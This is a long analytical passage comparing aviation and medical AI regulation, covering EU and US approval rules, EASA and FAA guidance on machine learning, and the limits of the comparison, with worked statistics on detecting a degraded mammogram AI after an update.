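In the European Union, a medical AI product must comply with the Medical Device Regulation and, later, with the AI Act. The device regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, so an outside organisation called a notified body must assess it, and the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance isn't enough. Many notified bodies are private companies and manufacturers pay their fees, so the arrangement has some of the same risks as delegated checking in aviation. Unlike Boeing's checkers, though, notified bodies don't work for the manufacturer.

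European rules on monitoring are stricter than American ones. Every manufacturer must have a plan for collecting evidence after sale, and must write safety reports at least every two years for products above the lowest class. Some older devices can stay on sale under earlier rules until the end of 2028.

From August 2028, the AI Act will add requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for medical devices. Like the American system, the Act lets a manufacturer describe future changes at the first assessment so that those changes don't require a new assessment.

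The Act treats aircraft differently. Most of its requirements don't apply to them directly, and the EU must instead build those requirements into aviation's own rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed handling medical devices in a similar way. Manufacturers had complained about having to meet two overlapping laws, while critics feared that patients would lose protections. The proposal would make the legal arrangements similar, but that doesn't mean device regulators would adopt aviation's methods.

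### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve machine learning. They usually approve a system by tracing each part back to a written requirement, so that an engineer can explain why it is there. This doesn't work for a neural network, because it consists of thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose. The FAA also notes that failure mode and effects analysis, the method behind the medical algorithmic audit, is difficult to apply to AI because engineers may be unable to identify the ways a system could go wrong.

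The FAA plans to start with AI in functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before airliners. Adding AI to a certified aircraft requires certifying it again. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for AI that stays fixed once it is in use, but it considers systems that keep learning in flight a subject for research. It also planned to take part directly in AI projects because they are so new, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

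Regulators give aircraft software a level from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only at levels C, D and E, according to its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. For systems that learn from data without labelled examples, it will accept only level D. EASA intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

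EASA has since made progress but has not issued final rules. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including systems that work with no person present (EASA, 2026). Under the draft, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for slightly less demanding checks unless its failure could be catastrophic, according to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) reports that engineers still lack official guidance on which tools and methods would satisfy EASA's objectives.

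ACAS X, the newest standard for the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision, uses risk models that engineers developed with machine learning. The engineers did the computing in advance and stored the results in fixed tables, which they could test extensively before any aircraft used them. A chatbot that can receive any question is much harder to test.

Most of what people in aviation have learned about automation comes from systems whose rules engineers wrote down. The pilots on Asiana 214 misunderstood their autothrottle, but its designers could explain what it had done and why. Medical AI often learns from data instead. This difference may not matter much when doctors borrow airline lessons about complacency or fading skills, because those lessons are about people. It matters more for approval, because aviation regulators have no long record of certifying software that learned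 from data. Medical regulators have more experience with such software, and the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has over 1,600 entries.

Ong and colleagues want doctors to think of AI as a "digital copilot", but the FAA's roadmap for aviation states that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". The FAA objects that describing software as a person blurs who is responsible for it. It wants pilots to remember that they can't reason or negotiate with the system, and it holds the designer responsible for how the system performs.

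Both aviation agencies also doubt that a person's presence makes a system safe. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation officials that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to take over. The FDA's test for decision support is less demanding, since it requires only that a clinician be able to review the advice.

Applied strictly, aviation's limits would rule out some medical AI already on sale. Aircraft software whose failure could kill a few passengers would normally be at level B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. Regulators also expect such a failure less than once in ten million flight hours. ChestLink, which clears some chest X-rays without a radiologist, missed a critical abnormality in its Danish test. The radiologists had missed things too, so banning the program would not have given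 the patients an error-free reading.

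## Which differences between patients and aircraft limit the comparison?

Doctors were debating what medicine should borrow from aviation long before the question involved AI. In 2011 the BMJ asked two doctors who also flew, *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation to patient safety?* Rogers (2011), an English anaesthetist and flying instructor, said yes, while Gaba (2011), who led simulation training at Stanford's medical school, said no.

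Rogers and Gaba disagreed most directly over anaesthesia. Rogers called its likeness to flying "dubious". He argued that pilots seldom have to diagnose anything, because the aircraft's computers display the fault and the remedy, while anaesthetists learn judgement from the emergencies they meet. For example, only a few patients whose airway is blocked after an operation need the breathing tube put back, and a doctor must have seen a fair number of these cases to know which patients do. Gaba thought aviation's ideas had worked particularly well in anaesthesia, intensive care, emergency medicine and surgery, where patients change quickly and staff rely heavily on technology.

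Rogers overstated how much pilots can learn from cockpit computers. The displays on Air France 447 never showed the cause of the problem, and Rogers himself mentions the Kegworth disaster, in which a crew shut down the wrong engine. But Gaba's description also leaves out much of the work AI now does. It fits a sepsis alert, while a radiologist reading a series of healthy women's mammograms is doing a very different job from a pilot in an emergency.

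Later writers mostly took positions between the two. In *Aviation and healthcare*, Kapur, Parand and colleagues (2015) compared the industries feature by feature and concluded that hospitals had much to learn from aviation but had to adapt the lessons. In *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, Macrae and Stewart (2019) described healthcare as perhaps 20 different industries and preferred to compare particular jobs. They suggested that a family doctor may have more in common with an aircraft maintenance engineer, who diagnoses faults fairly independently and hands work over to others, than with a pilot.

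AI has revived the argument over whether medicine can be compared to aviation. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (2026), Lazarus responds to a doctor whose plane had landed itself in fog and who wondered when machines would handle the trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus objects that autoland has a fixed runway and predictable physics, while in medicine people may not agree on the destination. Ong and colleagues, who defend the comparison, concede that patients vary, make their own decisions and depend on a more fragmented system of oversight. Lazarus, in turn, ends by recommending the example of a pilot who knows when to question the instruments, which is close to what Ong and colleagues want from a doctor with a "digital copilot". In *Patients Aren't Planes* (2026), Durney, a former professional pilot, also argues for adapting aviation's practices instead of copying them.

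Hardly anyone now defends wholesale copying, so the useful disagreement is about which differences damage which tools.

### Patients vary more than aircraft do

An airline can rely on a type certificate because each new aircraft is built to the same design as the one the regulator tested. Patients differ in age, anatomy and illness, so a program that works on one group may do worse on another. This variation weakens approval before sale more than it weakens checklists, because a surgical team can confirm any patient's name and antibiotic.

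Aircraft vary more in service than on the production line. Macrae and Stewart point out that any airliner is likely to have something broken at any given moment. Engineers and crews consult a minimum equipment list, which can exceed 400 pages, to decide whether the aircraft may fly. An entry might allow a flight with one part out of order if two others work and the crew avoid a certain manoeuvre.

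A company could write a similar list for an image reader. If a woman's earlier mammograms were missing, the program might still mark suspicious areas but no longer decide that one radiologist was enough to read the new one. If her scan came from an untested machine, the hospital would switch the program off. The company would have to test each combination first, and the list would cover only differences someone had thought to record.

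### Harm hides among expected bad outcomes

A contributor to KevinMD (2018) objected to safety leaders who compare hospitals' death rates with those of airlines. The comparison treats patients as the aircraft, but patients come to hospital because something is wrong with them, while airlines must regularly show that their aircraft work.

Radiotherapy allows a fairer comparison, because doctors can count deaths from wrongly delivered treatment separately from deaths from cancer. According to one reply to Gaba in the BMJ (2011), the risk is 2 to 15 deaths per million courses of treatment, which equals the airlines' record. The reply's airline figure, 5 to 50 deaths per million passenger trips, came from multiplying the 0.17 fatal accidents per million departures that Gaba had cited by 30 to 300 passengers.

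The multiplication gives deaths per million flights, not the risk to a single passenger. That risk is at most 0.17 per million, so a course of radiotherapy was at least 12 times as risky as a flight. If each hospital visit is compared with a flight instead, the risk over a course of 20 visits would be 0.1 to 0.75 per million per visit, which is close to the airline figure. Parts of medicine may therefore already be about as safe as flying, but harm from treatment is rarely as easy to distinguish from the effects of illness as it is in radiotherapy.

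This difference weakens incident reporting. Kapur and colleagues note that doctors often consider complications routine and so may not report them. AI can cause further harm that looks equally routine. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst before an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she defers to the tool and the biopsy finds nothing, the patient has had an unnecessary procedure that looks like a sensible precaution in the record.

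### Missed diagnoses surface late or never

A missed cancer may take years to appear, and some never do, because the patient moves away or dies of something else. Even when one appears, someone has to compare miss rates to tell whether the program has become worse, since every version misses some cancers.

Suppose an update to a mammogram program raises the share of cancers it misses from 20% to 25%. The number of cancers needed in each period, before and after the update, is approximately:

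n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares missed before and after. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change of this size. Putting in the numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, it takes about 180,000 screens to find 1,090 cancers before the update, and as many again to find 1,090 after it. Detecting a smaller change would take many more screens.

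| Share of cancers missed rises from 20% to | Cancers needed in each period | Screens needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 1,080,000 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 180,000 |
| 30% | 290 | 48,000 |
| 40% | 78 | 13,000 |

The large Swedish screening trial took 21 months to enrol about 106,000 women. At that pace, 180,000 screens would take three years, and researchers would then have to wait up to two more years for the last missed cancers to appear. By then the updated program would have missed about 55 cancers that the old version would have caught, and the company might have released several newer versions.

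An airliner crash is obvious, so investigators can start work the same day. An update that makes a medical AI system worse can go unnoticed until someone compares it with the previous version. Independent investigation and the power to ground a product are less useful for this kind of failure, because a regulator won't withdraw an update that nobody knows is worse.

### The doctor is not on board

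Pilots usually die in the crashes that kill their passengers, whereas Kapur and colleagues note that patient care very rarely kills the staff. A pilot who reports a confusing runway may be protecting herself the next time she lands there, while a doctor who reports an error takes a professional risk mainly to benefit other people's patients. Hospitals therefore need to protect people who report more strongly than airlines do, but they generally offer less protection.

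Unlike doctors, pilots share the danger, but this difference matters less for automation bias. The crews of Asiana 214 and Air France 447 still lost track of what their aircraft were doing, even though their own lives depended on watching their instruments. So we shouldn't expect doctors to check AI properly just because they have more to lose.

More personal risk could make doctors' decisions worse. In Toro-Tobon's example, a doctor who overrides an AI's recommendation to biopsy a nodule must document and justify her choice, and she is open to blame if the nodule turns out to be cancer. She can protect herself most easily by ordering the biopsy. A pilot who fears crashing has no comparable reason to follow advice he thinks is wrong.

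In both industries, the people who design the product are not there when it is used. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from AI developers to doctors. Lazarus contrasts this with aviation, where he thinks responsibility is clear even when an aircraft lands itself. The 737 MAX is a counterexample to his claim, because Boeing had counted on pilots to correct software that their manual didn't mention.

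### No two hospitals are equipped alike

Cockpit routines depend on people and equipment being interchangeable. A captain and first officer who have never met can fly together because each knows what the other will do. Rogers doubted that operating theatres could match this, because they involve more people with more varied skills, and staff constantly come and go. In theatres, the person who reads out the checklist often answers it too, so no second person checks the answers. Macrae and Stewart add that about a fifth of operations start with equipment missing.

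An aircraft also has one company responsible for making its parts work together. Boeing or Airbus designs the core of the aircraft, coordinates the makers of its engines and computers, and writes the maintenance procedures. A hospital, by contrast, may buy its scanner, records system and AI from three companies, none of which has tested the three products together.

One AI product can behave differently at each hospital, as the Epic sepsis model did. This makes national approval and shared safety alerts less useful. A hospital that receives an alert about a fault elsewhere must still check whether its own set-up has it.

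Poor records make that harder. Macrae and Stewart note that hospitals have no routine equivalent of a flight recorder. Stanford Hospital installed a similar system in four operating rooms in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but it deletes its videos after 30 days.

### Refusing to fly is safe, but refusing care is not

Rogers wrote that "you simply don't fly" if the weather, runway or equipment falls short of the standard. In *Comparing the Healthcare and Airline Industries*, Hassaballa, an intensive care doctor, describes a patient whose apparent pneumonia turned out to be a heart attack, though she had never had chest pain. He could not cancel her stay just because her case was difficult. Clay-Williams, a human factors researcher in Australia, suggested in the BMJ that military aircrews are a better model for doctors because they too have to keep working in the worst conditions.

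The same pressure weakens fixed limits on when staff may proceed. Kapur and colleagues cite James Reason's observation that people close to patients may bypass safeguards to help them. An airline captain can more easily refuse a passenger who wants to take off in a storm.

This difference matters less for AI than critics suggest. Switching off a mammogram program doesn't withhold care if a radiologist can read the images. The objection is strong where nobody can take over, such as in a rural clinic with no eye specialist or a department that has cut staff because the program did part of their work.

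### One fault, hundreds of hospitals

AI also makes medicine more like aviation, because a blind spot in a widely sold program can affect every hospital that uses the same version, just as a design fault can affect every aircraft of one type.

Suppose 300 hospitals use the same mammogram program and each screens 10,000 women a year. The program has a fault that makes it fail on the 1% of images taken with a particular scanner setting. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the fault affects 0.6 cancers a year at each hospital, too few for any hospital to notice on its own, but 180 a year across all 300. If one radiologist traces an unusual miss to the scanner setting, the company can correct the program at every hospital.

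Pooling results would also shorten the wait in the earlier calculation. Together these hospitals screen 3 million women a year, so they would reach 180,000 screens in about three weeks, although the missed cancers would still take up to two years to appear. The pooled figure could hide a program that had deteriorated at only a few sites, so someone would also need to check each hospital's results separately.

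The comparison with an aircraft type is therefore strongest for faults in the shared software and weaker for faults that come from local settings, scanners or staff.

### Models from within medicine

Medicine has its own ways of finding harm among people who are already ill. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring AI with methods from drug safety. Drug regulators have never been able to assume that every death means a product failed, and they expect the same product to affect patients differently.

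Waiting for reports also has limits in drug safety. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the painkiller Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. Randomised trials revealed the extra heart attacks because they had a comparison group. One trial raised suspicion in 2000, and another confirmed it in 2004, when Merck withdrew the drug after five years on sale.

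*Precision perioperative AI* argues that AI used around surgery needs testing as rigorous as that for drugs, ideally in randomised studies and at varied hospitals. A randomised trial can account for patients already being ill, because both groups are equally ill, and it is well suited to deciding whether to adopt a product at all. But a company may update its software several times before a trial ends, whereas a drug's formula stays the same even afterwards.

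Hospital laboratories offer a better model for checking updates. Suppose a laboratory has a control sample with a known potassium level of 5.0 units, and repeated measurements normally have a standard deviation of 0.1. Staff run the sample through the analyser every morning so that they can catch a fault before it harms a patient. If the result is above 5.3 or below 4.7, they stop reporting patients' results until they have found the fault.

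A hospital could do the same after an update by running the old and new versions on stored mammograms from patients known to have had cancer. Suppose 7% of the cancers are found only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. The share missed still rises by five percentage points, but because both versions read the same cancers, about 280 would be enough for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. The hospital or the company could have the answer in a day instead of five years.

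The laboratory's rule about when to stop matters as much as the sample. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends completing a monitoring plan before anyone turns the software on. The plan should state the software's expected performance, the thresholds for raising an alert, who is responsible, and when to return to an earlier version or retire the product.

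Testing AI on stored images can't detect a problem with the current scanner or a change in the patients who come for screening. Laboratories address part of this problem through external schemes that send the same sample to many hospitals and compare the results. A similar scheme for AI could send every hospital the same scans, which would have to be kept secret so that companies couldn't tune their programs to pass. Staff could also test the scanner by imaging a standard plastic test object, but it would be a poor substitute for a patient.
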